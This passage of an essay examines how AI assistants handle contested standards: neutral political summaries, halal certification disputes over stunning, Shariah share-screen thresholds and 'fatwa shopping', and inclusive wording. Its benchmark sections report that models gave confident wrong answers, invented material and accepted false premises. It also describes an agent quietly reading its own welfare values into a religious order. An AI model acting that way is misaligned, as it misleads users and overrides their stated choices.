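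But an answer can seem neutral only because it is too vague to tell readers anything, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favour one party. Readers' perceptions are good evidence about tone and omissions, but much weaker evidence about truth. Anthropic sets Claude the more demanding goal of describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. Conservative and liberal readers can each check the part of a summary that describes their own side.

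The laboratories' own results suggest that a model can approach neutrality but not fully reach it. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score a perfect zero on its test. Anthropic notes that fewer models will pass a test that includes more dimensions of even-handedness, and that it chose a compromise between thoroughness and an achievable standard. It also states that political bias has no agreed definition. Better training might reduce the part of the difficulty that comes from ordinary imperfection. The rest arises because reasonable conceptions of neutrality require different answers to the same question.

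### The voter-ID dispute, summarised three ways

Suppose an official at a federal agency asks the agency's AI assistant for "an unbiased summary of the voter-ID dispute". Many American states require voters to show identification. Supporters say this prevents fraud and protects confidence in elections, while opponents say it keeps eligible citizens from voting.

She could mean that each side should get equal space, that space should be in proportion to the evidence, or that the assistant should make no evaluative statements. To see how the results differ, imagine that the assistant has found good research on one state. Investigators there confirmed 10 cases of people impersonating other voters among 30 million votes. Turnout was 61% before the law and 60% after it, and careful studies attribute little or none of the fall to the law. About 5% of eligible voters have no suitable identification.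 (All these figures are invented.)

| Question | Equal space | In proportion to the evidence | No evaluative statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law prevent fraud? | "Supporters say it stops people voting in another person's name. Opponents say this hardly ever happens." | "The fraud this law could stop appears to be very rare." | "Investigators confirmed 10 cases among 30 million votes." |
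| Does it keep eligible people from voting? | "Opponents say it excludes people without ID. Supporters say turnout has barely changed." | "Some eligible voters lack ID, but studies have found little or no effect on turnout." | "About 5% of eligible voters lack ID. Turnout was 61% before the law and 60% after." |
| Should the state keep the law? | A paragraph for each side | A short note that the research cannot settle this | A record of how legislators voted |

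If each side gets equal space, the official learns what each says but not which factual claims are true. The method also assumes that she knows how many sides there are. Some people want the state to require identification and issue it free to everyone. Counting words can't settle whether they should get a third of the summary, a sentence or nothing, because that depends on which viewpoints are legitimate.

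The second version is more informative, and here it would disappoint both sides, because the evidence weighs against supporters' main claim about fraud and opponents' main claim about turnout. But it depends on the assistant's judgment of the research. A supporter could fairly point out that impersonation is hard to detect, so confirmed cases may understate it. It also gives most of its space to what researchers can measure. Someone who thinks that wrongly turning away even one voter is intolerable, or that elections need visible safeguards whatever the fraud figures, would find their main concern covered only in a line at the end.

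Even if the assistant avoids evaluation because that seems safest, it still chooses which facts to present. Placing two turnout figures side by side may lead the reader to conclude that the law caused the fall in turnout, which the studies mostly rule out. To correct that impression, the assistant would have to evaluate how strong the evidence is. The official would also learn how legislators voted but not why people care.

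The federal rules don't clearly favour one version. Truth-seeking points towards the second. The Department of Energy's requirement not to disadvantage any viewpoint seems closer to the first or third. OpenAI's grader might accept any of them, depending on whether it classed the factual claims as matters on which several legitimate viewpoints exist. It would penalise the assistant for announcing its own opinion on whether the state should keep the law.

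If the official gives no further guidance, the assistant can treat the factual and moral parts differently. It can report what the evidence supports on fraud and turnout, including the limits of that evidence, and give supporters and opponents comparable space on whether the law is worth having. It should avoid using "voter suppression" and "election integrity" as its own descriptions, since each is one side's term. It can also explain its choice by adding, "I judged the factual claims by the evidence and gave both sides equal space on the question of values," so that she can ask for equal space throughout if she wants it.

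She might instead reply that her director dislikes the finding on turnout and wants it removed. The order lets a model take a side when the user asks, so the assistant can help her write a brief for the law's opponents, provided it invents nothing. But it should label the brief as one side's case, because she is no longer asking for an unbiased summary.

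## "Halal" food: a standard with several recognised authorities

Many Muslims accept that scholars and certifying bodies can say what "halal" requires. By contrast, a government can define "unbiased" for the software it buys, but nobody else has to accept that definition. An assistant ordering a halal chicken can look up the requirements, but it will find several answers from bodies that disagree and that each have a following.

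### What Muslims agree on and where they differ

Halal means permissible under Islamic law, and its opposite is haram, or forbidden. Muslims broadly agree that pork, blood, intoxicating drinks and the meat of animals that died by themselves are haram. They also agree that a chicken or sheep must be alive when the slaughterer cuts its throat, and that he should say God's name as he does it. (Scholars disagree about whether the meat is still halal if he leaves the blessing out.)

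The detailed rules come from schools of law. Sunni Muslims have four main schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which recognise one another as valid. Shia Muslims have their own. The rules on seafood, for example, differ between schools. Most Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali scholars allow nearly all sea animals, while Hanafi scholars generally allow only fish and disagree about whether prawns count as fish.

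Authorities also differ on traces of alcohol. Wine is plainly forbidden, but a vanilla flavouring may contain a little ethanol as a solvent, and some authorities permit a trace too small to make anyone drunk. The Halal Food Authority's *Definition Of Halal* requires processed food to be free of ethanol. Taken literally, that would exclude some bread, because yeast produces ethanol. The rule presumably concerns alcohol that a manufacturer adds.

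Industrial slaughter has raised new disputes. A rotating blade can kill poultry much faster than a person can, and some certifiers accept it if a Muslim starts the machine and says the blessing. Others require a person to cut each bird and say a blessing over it. Many slaughterhouses also stun animals, often with an electric current, so that they are unconscious when cut. With cattle, workers may follow the throat cut with thoracic sticking, a second cut into the large vessels near the heart that makes the animal bleed out faster. If the second cut comes too soon, it is hard to tell which cut killed the animal, so certifiers that allow the practice must set a minimum wait between the two.

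To a believer, halal food is what God permits. No certifier claims to have invented that standard, and a certifier can be wrong about it, just as Dworkin's father could be wrong about fairness. But hardly any shopper can inspect a slaughterhouse, so most rely on a certifier they trust.

### National certifiers and recognition abroad

State-backed halal certification makes an agent's job easier in some countries. In Malaysia, the government's department of Islamic development, JAKIM, runs certification, so an agent shopping in Kuala Lumpur can usually just look for its logo. Indonesia divides the work between MUI, a national council of scholars that gives religious rulings, and BPJPH, a government agency that administers the certificates. In Singapore, the Islamic religious council, MUIS, does both jobs.

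These bodies have no scriptural rule on electric stunning to follow. Fuseini points out in *The compatibility of modern slaughter techniques with halal slaughter* that most of the disputed technologies appeared many centuries after the religious texts. A large proportion of Islamic scholars in Britain consider electrical stunning consistent with halal slaughter if it is reversible, meaning that the animal would recover if its throat were not cut. Malaysia's 2009 standard and MUI's 2012 rules also allow reversible stunning.

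The standards institute of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation also publishes an international halal standard, from which the Gulf states developed theirs. According to Fuseini (2021), the 2011 edition mentioned non-lethal stunning of poultry. The 2019 edition permits reversible electrical stunning for other species but does not mention poultry. It is therefore unclear whether the usual method of stunning chickens is now prohibited, and an agent told to follow the international standard would have to guess.

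National authorities can't inspect every foreign slaughterhouse, so they assess foreign certifiers and accept certificates from the ones they approve. This recognition can be mutual. The Halal Food Authority (HFA), a British certifier, lists accreditation by JAKIM, BPJPH and bodies in the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. According to Halal Times, Indonesia has set a deadline of 17 October 2026 for certifying imported food, so such approval will soon matter more commercially.

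Recognition makes meat easier to export, but it doesn't oblige any Muslim to eat the meat. An agent can infer from JAKIM's approval that HFA is not a fringe body, but not whether a particular customer in Britain trusts HFA.

### Two British certifiers

In Britain, private certifiers compete, and two of the best known disagree about stunning. The Halal Food Authority (HFA) allows it for poultry and sheep if it doesn't kill the animal, a principle it calls "no stunning to kill". Chickens pass through electrified water, and an official vet has to confirm that the current doesn't kill them. The HFA prohibits captive bolts, which damage the skull or brain, and rejects mechanical slaughter. The Halal Monitoring Committee (HMC) also rejects mechanical slaughter, but it has never accepted stunning or gassing, according to its *HMC Response to KFC & Stunning*.

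An agent could easily miss this difference. Halal Monitoring Committee's *HMC Criteria for Halal* lists the main requirements: a live and healthy animal, a blessing said over each animal by a Muslim slaughterman, a cut by hand, and a check that he has severed at least three of the four main vessels. It calls these criteria "universal" and accepted by all. The list doesn't mention stunning, and HFA could probably agree to most of it.

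Both bodies hold that a bird killed by the current is haram, but they differ about the risk. HMC says it adopted its policy because stunning endangers "the entire Halal ethos". Halal Monitoring Committee's *Frequently Asked Question* reports that its founders had found animals that died from the stun, along with missed blessings and live birds in the scalding tank. HFA relies on low currents and veterinary checks to prevent stunning from killing birds. Part of the dispute is therefore factual, and better measurements of how many birds die from the stun could narrow it. The rest is about how much certainty a Muslim needs before eating the meat.

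Some scholars take a position between the two. In SeekersGuidance's *Stunning Chickens and Halal Certification*, a scholar says that stunning is unlawful but the meat is halal if the animal survives the stunning. He still advises people in Britain to rely on HMC. Someone who follows this advice might eat stunned chicken at a friend's house but not buy it.

People also disagree about stunning on animal welfare grounds. British law exempts Muslim and Jewish slaughter from the usual requirement to stun, and a petition to end the exemption had almost 50,000 signatures by August 2026. That month, Hyphen's *No clear evidence non-stun slaughter causes more welfare breaches, FSA finds* (2026) reported on the food regulator's figures. If an assistant has learned to regard stunning as kinder and quietly buys stunned chicken for that reason, it is reading its own values into a religious request. It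 can raise the issue openly if the user has also asked for high welfare standards.

### Ordering one chicken

Suppose a man in Birmingham tells his agent, "Get me a halal chicken for Friday." The agent finds two. A supermarket sells an HFA-certified chicken, stunned before slaughter, for £6. A butcher sells an HMC-certified one, unstunned, for £9. (The shops and prices are invented.)

| Reading | What the agent goes by | What it buys |
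|---|---|---|
| The user's conception | He thinks the bird only has to be alive when the knife reaches it | Supermarket chicken |
| The user's conception | He thinks any stunning makes the meat doubtful | Butcher's chicken |
| Authoritative interpretation | He accepts HFA's rulings | Supermarket chicken |
| Authoritative interpretation | His mosque tells its members to rely on HMC | Butcher's chicken |
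| The assistant's own reading | Most halal chicken in the country is stunned | Supermarket chicken |
| The assistant's own reading | Choose a bird that both certifiers' rules allow | Butcher's chicken |

Each reading can lead to either chicken, so the agent can't finish the order just by deciding whether to defer to the user or to an authority, and it also needs to know something about this man.

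If an assistant knows nothing about which standard the user follows, it might go by what is usual. Defra's *Results of the 2024 FSA Slaughter Sector Survey in England and Wales* (2024) covers every slaughterhouse operating in one week of February. That week, slaughterhouses stunned about 3.5 million chickens for halal meat and killed about 450,000 without stunning, so roughly 88% of halal chickens were stunned. For sheep, the figure was only about 65%. These production figures don't show what proportion of Muslims are content with stunned meat. Some may buy it because it is cheap and nearby, or because nobody told them it was stunned.

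When an agent can't check a single order with the man, it has good reason to buy the butcher's chicken, which is the more cautious default. HFA has always accepted unstunned meat, according to Halal Focus, and has a separate "Traditional Halal" mark for it, so an unstunned bird from an HMC butcher should be acceptable to people on both sides of the stunning dispute. The possible mistakes are also unequal, since being too strict would cost the man an extra £3, while being too lax could lead him to eat something he believes God has forbidden.

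This is less attractive as a permanent rule. A family that accepts HFA's certificate would pay extra every week to meet a requirement it doesn't hold, and some users prefer stunning for animal welfare reasons. If every agent followed this rule, the strictest certifier would in effect define "halal" for everyone.

### Clues and one question

The agent may learn enough from the man's past purchases. If he has bought chicken from HMC butchers thirty times, passing a cheaper supermarket on the way, he probably cares about the difference. Thirty purchases of supermarket chicken would be weaker evidence that he doesn't, because he may have assumed that "halal" on the packet meant unstunned. HMC says it understands that some KFC branches sell HFA-certified chicken that is stunned and hand-slaughtered. A regular customer at those branches may accept stunning, or may never have asked whether the chicken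 was stunned.

The agent can learn less from his location. It can find out which shops deliver to him, and in Malaysia it would have reason to look for JAKIM's logo, but two Muslim neighbours in Birmingham may rely on different certifiers.

The agent also has to read labels carefully. Defra recorded no unstunned halal chickens going to supermarkets, so a supermarket bird is probably stunned unless it is labelled as unstunned. Of the 51 slaughterhouses that stunned animals for halal meat, 21 certified themselves, named no certifier or didn't answer, so the word "halal" on a menu isn't enough if the man trusts only independent certification.

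The agent could settle most of this by asking, "Are you happy with stunned chicken, or do you only eat unstunned, such as HMC?" It can remember the answer so that it needn't ask again next Friday. Asking which school of law he follows would be less useful. Many people don't know, and scholars within the same school disagree about stunning, so the agent might still not know which chicken to choose.

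### Users who are looser or stricter than the certifiers

Some Muslims avoid pork and alcohol but buy supermarket chicken with no halal certificate. They may rely on a verse of the Qur'an that permits the food of Jews and Christians. The practice has precedent, since a few decades ago Muslims in Europe commonly regarded conventionally slaughtered meat as halal.

If a user explains that this is what she means by "halal", the agent should buy the ordinary chicken. Her standard is looser than any certifier's, but it still rules out pork. The agent shouldn't describe the chicken as certified, though, and it should check with her if she is cooking for guests, who may understand the word differently.

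The case would be different if she wanted a pork pie and asked the agent to call it halal because she was hungry. She is free to eat the pie, and the agent can order it, but no recognised view supports calling it halal. If the agent used the word anyway, "halal" would no longer rule out any food.

A stricter user might accept only birds that were fed no animal by-products and were turned to face Mecca at slaughter. Neither requirement appears in HMC's published list, so for this user an HMC certificate is necessary but not sufficient. The agent can ask the butcher about both. If he doesn't know, it should report that it found nothing suitable instead of buying the nearest match. It could also suggest salmon, since fish doesn't require ritual slaughter.

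The man who ordered the chicken might also switch authorities after seeing the prices. If he has refused stunned meat for years and now says he accepts HFA certification, he may have changed his mind or may just want to save £3. An agent has little right to question him about his reasons. The stakes are higher in Islamic finance, where a company can choose the scholars who assess its products.

### Guessing a school from an identity

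An agent might try to infer a user's school from his name, nationality or language instead of asking. The schools do vary by region, with Hanafi law common in Turkey and Pakistan, Maliki law in Morocco, and Shafi'i law in Malaysia and Indonesia.

But a man with a Pakistani surname may be Shia, follow another Sunni school or have left Islam, and a convert called Susan may be stricter than any of her neighbours. If the agent assumes a school without saying so, the user can't correct the guess and may notice only that prawns have disappeared from their shopping suggestions.

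Even a correct guess about a user's branch of Islam or school of law can do harm, because an agent that records "Shia" or "Hanafi" may pass the label on to shops or other software. Such a record could be dangerous in a country that persecutes a religious minority, and British data protection law gives extra protection to information about religious belief. Recording "buys unstunned chicken" instead is more useful for the order and reveals less, although it is still sensitive.

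Past purchases are better evidence than ancestry because the user chose the food himself. An agent should still use them only to guess which chicken he wants, not to draw conclusions about his faith.

### Which school models favour

When a user names no school, a model may still favour one. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026) tested for this with 800 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four answers, one from each Sunni school, all counted as valid. The researchers shuffled the options, hid the schools' names and asked 26 models to reply with a single letter. A model with no preference should choose each school's answer about 25% of the time.

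The most common school varied between models. Gemini 3 Flash divided its answers almost evenly among the schools. GPT-5.1 gave the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, while models built for Arabic leaned towards the Hanafi answer, giving it 32% to 33% of the time. More accurate models tended to be more balanced, though the link was only moderate. A Maliki who asks an open question may therefore receive a Hanbali or Hanafi answer, depending on the assistant, with no way of knowing it.

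The models' exact preferences are uncertain because the reported results are inconsistent. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5's imbalance remained significant after they corrected for testing so many models. Its chi-squared value, which measures how far the answers depart from an even split, was about 16. But if GPT-5.1 gave 35.6% of its 800 answers to one school, its value would be at least 48, and its imbalance would be significant too.

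The questions also may not always distinguish between the schools. One asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. The Hanafi answer is yes, and the other three are all "no" in slightly different words. A model that answers "no" has to pick one of three answers that differ mainly in phrasing, so its choice may show little about which school it favours.

### How well models know the law

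When a user names a school, it is clear which answer they want, but the model may still get that school's answer wrong. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 questions with an answer from each of the four Sunni schools, in English and Arabic, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. The prompts named the school, so the study measured how accurately models gave that school's answer, not which school they defaulted to.

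In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of the Hanafi questions, 49% of the Hanbali, 41% of the Shafi'i and 37% of the Maliki. The researchers suspect this is because the web contains more Hanafi material. In Arabic, the language of the original source, GPT-4o's average was 28%, compared with 46% in English, and the gaps between schools nearly disappeared. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders in English but less well in Arabic.

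On a tenth of the questions, they also told each model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt. In English, GPT-4o never did, and about 45% of its answers were wrong. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the questions and got only 1% wrong. When a stricter prompt added that the researcher would go to prison over a mistake, the Arabic-focused model Fanar declined 84% of the questions in Arabic but only 4% in English. These percentages are rough because there were just 48 questions in each language, but telling models to be careful clearly didn't work reliably.

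*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 718 items drawn from 38 legal texts and seven schools, three of them Shia. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 did best of the nine models tested, at 67.65% correct, but 21.25% of its answers contained invented or false material. The leading models declined to answer less than 4% of the time.

GPT-5 gave a complete and correct list of a rule's conditions only 47% of the time, but it was right on 71% of the tasks about general legal maxims. A model may therefore explain the purpose of halal slaughter well and still get a certifier's conditions wrong, so an agent should read the certifier's current rules instead of recalling them.

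Elmahjub and colleagues also included 51 questions with a false premise. One asked the model to list the eight conditions a certain contract requires, although the source gives six, and Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 4 of the 51 premises, but five of the nine models accepted more than 40%. A user who writes "since all scholars allow stunning, order the cheap one" is also relying on a false premise, and an agent that accepts it is judging what scholars think by what the user prefers.

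Developers have since released newer models, which may well be more accurate. The tests are also only indirect evidence of how well a model understands halal food rules. The questions in *Sacred or Synthetic?* concern worship, marriage, divorce and almsgiving, and the legal questions in *IslamicMMLU* have no food category.

### Whether a machine may give a ruling

Some religious authorities would object even if the models were accurate. Nahdlatul Ulama, a very large Indonesian Muslim organisation, forbids Muslims from relying on an AI system's answer as a religious ruling. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Muslim scholars have widely warned against letting unvetted systems issue rulings, because such systems lack moral integrity, human judgment and awareness of the questioner's circumstances.

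Part of this objection concerns what a ruling is. Atif and colleagues explain that *ijtihad*, the work of reasoning to an answer on a new question, literally means striving to the utmost. In Sunni tradition, a jurist who makes a sincere effort earns a reward even when he is wrong. A model can produce the same sentence as a jurist, but it is doubtful that the model has made an effort in this sense, and it is hard to say who is responsible for its mistakes. The tradition also respects a jurist who declines to rule. According to a proverb among jurists, whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge, and most of the models in these tests fall short by that measure.

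An agent can help the man in Birmingham without ruling on what is halal. It can tell him that HFA certified the supermarket's chicken, and that HFA allows stunning but HMC doesn't, all of which he can check. If he asks whether stunned chicken is really halal, the agent can set out the main positions and suggest that he ask a scholar or mosque he trusts. If he still wants an answer from the agent, it should at least ask which school he follows, so that it doesn't choose one for him. It should then report what that school's scholars say and cite its sources, so that a scholar can correct any mistakes.

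## "Shariah-compliant" investments: choosing the authority that gives the wanted answer

A Muslim saver asks an assistant, "Is this software company Shariah-compliant?" Shariah, or Islamic law, forbids *riba*, which most scholars take to include all interest. Nearly every listed company pays interest on loans or earns it on bank deposits, so she could buy hardly any shares if scholars allowed no exceptions. They have instead set limits on how far a company may deal in interest, and these limits vary between boards of scholars.

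### How a share screen works

The first stage of a share screen removes companies in forbidden lines of business, such as brewers, casinos, pork producers and conventional banks. Screens differ on some industries. S&P Dow Jones Indices excludes arms makers from its Dow Jones Islamic series but not from its S&P Shariah series. MSCI (2025) excludes most hotels, but FTSE Russell's *FTSE IdealRatings Islamic Indices Screening* (2024) does not list them. A supermarket that sells a little wine can still pass, because these screens allow up to about 5% of a company's income to come from forbidden sources. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) set the same limit for its Dow Jones series.

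The second stage compares a company's debt and interest-earning cash with its size. Some screens measure size by total assets, the accounting value of everything the company owns. Others use market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, often averaged over two or three years.

AAOIFI, the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions, publishes one widely used set of limits in *Financial Paper (Shares and Bonds)* (2021). Its scholars adopted them in 2004. The other limits in the table come from index providers, which publish lists of shares for funds to follow. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dow Jones Islamic Market Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026) sets out the Dow Jones limits, which took effect on 21 September 2026. FTSE Russell has two series, and *FTSE Yasaar Global Equity Shariah Index Series* (2026) sets out the limits for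 the stricter-sounding one.

| Screen | Measure of size | Debt | Cash and interest-bearing items | Receivables plus cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAOIFI | Market value | 30% | 30% (deposits) | No limit |
| S&P Dow Jones Indices, Islamic Market | Market value, 24-month average | 30% | 30% | No limit |
| MSCI, main series | Total assets | 30% to enter, 33.33% to stay | 30% to enter, 33.33% to stay | 46% to enter, 70% to stay |
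| MSCI, M-Series | Market value, 36-month average | 30% to enter, 33.33% to stay | 30% to enter, 33.33% to stay | 46% to enter, 49% to stay |
| FTSE Russell, Yasaar | Total assets | 33.333% | 33.333% | 50% |
| FTSE Russell, IdealRatings | Market value, 24-month average, or total assets if larger | 33% | 33% | No limit |

(Receivables are money that customers owe the company. Several screens also give some leeway to companies that drift slightly over a limit.)

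AAOIFI holds that borrowing at interest is forbidden whatever the amount, even for a company within the limits, and that the general rule is against owning shares in companies that do it. The limits define an exception to the rule on owning shares, and one of its conditions is that a shareholder gives away her part of the forbidden income. If a company with 100 million shares earned £2 million in interest, someone with 500 shares would owe £10, even if the company paid no dividend. MSCI's method deducts a proportion of the dividend, so in that case she would owe nothing.

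### One company, two answers

Suppose the software company has debt of £30 million, total assets of £80 million and a market value that has been steady at £200 million for years. Its debt is 37.5% of its assets but 15% of its market value. Assuming it passes every other test, it would fail under MSCI's main series and FTSE Yasaar but pass under AAOIFI, Dow Jones, MSCI's M-Series and FTSE IdealRatings, so MSCI and FTSE each have one standard that it passes and one that it fails.

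Suppose the share price drops by 60%, so the market value is £80 million. The company has borrowed nothing more, but its debt is now 37.5% of its market value too, so it fails AAOIFI's limit, which uses the current price. It would have failed as soon as its value dropped below £100 million. Dow Jones uses a two-year average, which would take about 20 months to fall to £100 million. AAOIFI requires shareholders to observe its rules for as long as they hold a share, so the saver might have to sell just after losing more than half her money.

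When FTSE launched its asset-based indices, it gave as a reason to prefer them that a company could not pass merely because the market had moved. It also called the approach more conservative. That is true for the software company, but the asset-based test is easier for a company whose market value is lower than its assets.

### How often the screens disagree

*When Values-Based Screens Disagree* (Qadi, Sharma and Medda, 2025) applied seven rulebooks to American shares for every month from 1999 to 2024. Excluding companies in forbidden lines of business left about 940,000 monthly observations. All seven rulebooks admitted the share in 17.9% of these, all seven rejected it in 46.3%, and they disagreed in the other 35.9%. So when at least one rulebook admitted a share, at least one other rejected it about two thirds of the time. The pairs of rulebooks that disagreed most often, about 25% to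 27% of the time, combined one based on market value with one based on assets.

These reconstructions don't reproduce the providers' official lists or their scholars' rulings on particular companies. The researchers also had only a rough estimate of forbidden income. When they dropped the income test, disagreement rose to 47.3%, because fewer companies failed every provider's screen. The figures may not apply to countries where companies can use Islamic financing.

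The study also confirms that price movements strongly affect a share's status. Under AAOIFI's limits, applied to each month's market value, a change in market value alone was enough to explain 65.6% of the cases in which a permitted share became forbidden. About half of the breaches caused only by a change in the measure of size reversed within three months. Qadi and colleagues add that these changes of status are not necessarily noise, because a falling price may reflect real trouble that the accounts don't yet show.

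An investor who stays with one authority can also get different answers over time. In September 2023, Dow Jones and S&P dropped their limits on cash and receivables. *The Price of Permission* (Qadi, Sharma and Medda, 2026) calculates that this made 313 American companies permissible under one or both rulebooks. Three years later, both providers restored a cash limit and tightened their debt limits. S&P Dow Jones Indices estimated that the share of companies passing its Dow Jones screen would fall from 53.8% to 46.7%. A debt-free company with cash worth 40% of its average market value would have been forbidden until 2023, permitted for three years and then forbidden again.

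### Picking the authority after the verdict

Scholars back all of these screens. Yasaar's Shariah board must approve every addition to its FTSE series, MSCI has a committee of scholars, and the Dow Jones changes follow a supervisory board's opinion. The saver could therefore cite a real authority for any share that passes at least one screen. Adding two more companies to the example shows what goes wrong.

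| Company | Debt | Total assets | Market value | FTSE Yasaar (assets) | AAOIFI (market value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 30 | 80 | 200 | Fails at 37.5% | Passes at 15% |
| Retailer | 25 | 100 | 60 | Passes at 25% | Fails at 41.7% |
| Builder | 40 | 100 | 100 | Fails at 40% | Fails at 40% |

FTSE Yasaar excludes the software company and AAOIFI excludes the retailer, so a saver who follows either authority consistently can buy only one of the two. A saver who consults FTSE Yasaar about the retailer and AAOIFI about the software company can buy both, although neither authority approved that combination. This is hollowing by choice of authority, and it is harder to notice than a user redefining a word because each individual verdict is genuine.

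The standard still rules out some investments, since neither of these two would admit the builder. In the American data, all seven rulebooks excluded 46% of the shares in permitted businesses, so even a person free to choose among them could not have bought those shares. But the more authorities she is willing to consult, the fewer investments she will have to give up, and "Shariah-compliant" ends up forbidding only what every authority rejects.

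Using a lenient standard is different from switching standards to get the wanted answer. FTSE IdealRatings would pass both the software company and the retailer, because it uses total assets whenever average market value is lower. An investor who adopts it for everything has an easy standard, but it still rules out the builder, however much she wants the shares.

Institutions can prevent the problem by naming their authority in advance. The State Bank of Pakistan, for example, has adopted some of AAOIFI's standards and set out its amendments clause by clause, so a bank there can look up the rule before it designs a product.

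### Fatwa shopping and form over substance

A fatwa is a scholar's ruling, and critics call the search for a convenient one "fatwa shopping". Individual savers can do it, but businesses have more opportunity, because a bank can choose and pay the scholars who assess its products. Index providers have commercial interests too, and MSCI earns fees that depend on how much money its indices attract. When MSCI proposed looser limits, it said it wanted wider coverage of the market and fewer companies dropping in and out of its indices. It then raised the ceiling on receivables plus cash in its main series from 33.33% to 70%. Its scholars approved the new method and may have had sound religious reasons, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they did.

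In his 2006 book on Islamic finance, the economist Mahmoud El-Gamal argued more broadly that much of the industry earns its fees by rebuilding conventional products out of old contract forms, which he called "Shariah arbitrage". For example, a bank can sell a customer some metal for £105, payable in a year, and arrange for him to resell it at once for £100. He then has £100 and owes £105, just as he would with a loan at 5% interest. Each sale may be valid, but the customer ends up in the position that the ban on interest was supposed to prevent. Harvard's Islamic Finance Project (2020) reports a similar worry among its contributors, that the "spirit" of Islamic finance and its potential for sharing risk may be at stake.

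Muhammad Taqi Usmani, the Pakistani jurist who chaired AAOIFI's board of scholars, raised this kind of objection to sukuk in 2007. Sukuk are certificates that give investors a share in an asset, and AAOIFI recommends them as the lawful substitute for bonds. Investors are supposed to share in the asset's gains and losses. But many issuers had promised to buy the asset back at its original price, whatever it was worth by then, so investors got regular payments and their capital back, as bondholders do.

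In February 2008, AAOIFI's board ruled that the managers of many types of sukuk could not promise in advance to repurchase the assets at face value, though they could promise to pay the market price. The board still allowed some face-value promises for leased assets. AAOIFI has since revisited who owns the assets in a draft standard on sukuk, which Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* discusses. The 2008 ruling is still good evidence against the most cynical view of the industry, because the scholars told issuers that a popular and profitable structure was wrong.

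### Mercy and need

Defenders of plural rulings can cite a popular saying that scholars' disagreement is a mercy. An ordinary believer can't settle a dispute between jurists and isn't expected to. If qualified scholars disagree in good faith, she can follow one whose ruling she can live with. The Global Treasurer's *Opportunity Knocks for Islamic Index-based Products* (2006) describes scholars working out index rules "in a spirit of compromise". Nobody claims that scripture specifies a ratio of 30% to a 24-month average, so a person who prefers a different ratio isn't obviously evading anything.

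The other defence is need. AAOIFI justifies its exception partly by general need and the principle of removing hardship, and adds that most bodies issuing fatwas accept the exception. A Muslim employee who could not own shares might have no workable pension. On this view, the limits are a considered response to an economy where interest is nearly unavoidable.

Both defences strongly support having several rulings and letting a person follow a lenient one, but they give much less support to choosing a new authority for each share. Many classical jurists accepted disagreement between the schools but still condemned collecting the easiest ruling on every question, which they called *tatabbu' al-rukhas* (the pursuit of concessions). Need rarely justifies the habit either, because a saver can already choose from thousands of permitted companies.

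### When a user asks for a screen that says yes

Suppose the saver has always followed the FTSE Yasaar list. She learns that the software company fails it and writes, "Find me a screen that lets it through." An assistant can compare a company with every published rulebook in seconds, a search that used to take patience and contacts.

The assistant should answer her, because which screens a company passes is a factual question and the money is hers. But it should also report the screens the company fails. Because she asked it to look only for approvals, it should name the rulebook behind any approval instead of saying that the share "is Shariah-compliant".

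It can then ask whether she would accept AAOIFI's limits even when they rule out shares she wants. If she owns the retailer, the assistant might write: "You could buy the software company under AAOIFI's rules, but your shares in the retailer would fail them. Do you want to use AAOIFI's rules for everything?" She may have a good reason to say yes, because a software company's accounts often leave out much of what makes it valuable, so market value is arguably the fairer measure of its size. If she would rather hold both companies, the assistant can still place the order, but it shouldn't describe her portfolio as following either authority.

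This is easier to raise before she has a share in mind. If she has named no authority, the assistant can ask which one she or her scholar relies on before looking up the company. Buying an Islamic fund also means adopting a rulebook, though savers may not realise it. Of the two American funds that Qadi and colleagues examined, one follows S&P's rules and the other FTSE's. For a saver with no preference, a share that passes every major screen is a safe default, as unstunned chicken is for meat, but requiring this would have excluded more than four fifths of the American observations.

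Researchers have begun to test models on this material, for instance with *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic financial and Shariah-compliant reasoning. Accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem, because a model that applies each rulebook perfectly could still help a user pick the one that gives the answer they want. Accuracy also requires current documents. An assistant that relies on memory may well give the Dow Jones debt limit as 33% and omit the cash limit, an answer that was correct until two weeks ago.

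An agent that manages the shares has to keep checking them after it buys. The saver should decide beforehand what the agent does when a falling price pushes a company over the limit. Selling immediately will often mean selling shares that would have become permissible again within months, but waiting may break the rule she chose. Some rulebooks specify a grace period that the agent can follow. If hers doesn't, she can ask a scholar, and the agent shouldn't invent a grace period to save money.

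The request is more serious if it comes from a fund manager who wants to sell the software company's shares to other Muslims. His customers would see the label but wouldn't know that he had searched for an authority that would allow it. The assistant can help him compare rulebooks for a new fund, but he should choose one for the whole fund and name it in the sales material. If the fund has already promised investors that it follows FTSE Yasaar, an approval from AAOIFI doesn't entitle him to buy the shares.

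## "Make it inclusive": writing when authorities and the people described disagree

When a clinic manager tells an assistant to "make this job advert inclusive", the choice of words affects the doctors who might apply and the patients the advert describes, whereas a saver who picks a lenient rulebook mainly affects her own money. The doctors and patients aren't part of the conversation, and they may disagree about what inclusive writing is.

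Suppose her draft contains this sentence: "The doctor will utilise his expertise to facilitate the treatment of patients with autism."

| Reading of "inclusive" | Result |
|---|---|
| Gender-neutral forms | "The doctor will utilise their expertise to facilitate the treatment of patients with autism." |
| Terms the described group prefers | "The doctor will utilise his expertise to facilitate the treatment of autistic patients." |
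| Plain language, so that more people can read it | "The doctor will use his skills to treat patients with autism." |
| No special marking, because the ordinary form already covers everyone | The sentence stays as it is. |

An English advert can avoid most of the conflict. "You will use your skills to treat autistic patients" is plain, mentions nobody's sex and contains no unusual forms. But the wording "autistic patients" still favours one side of a dispute, and addressing the reader as "you" doesn't help in a notice about other people. In French and German, where most nouns for people have a gender, it is harder to satisfy every reading of "inclusive" at once.

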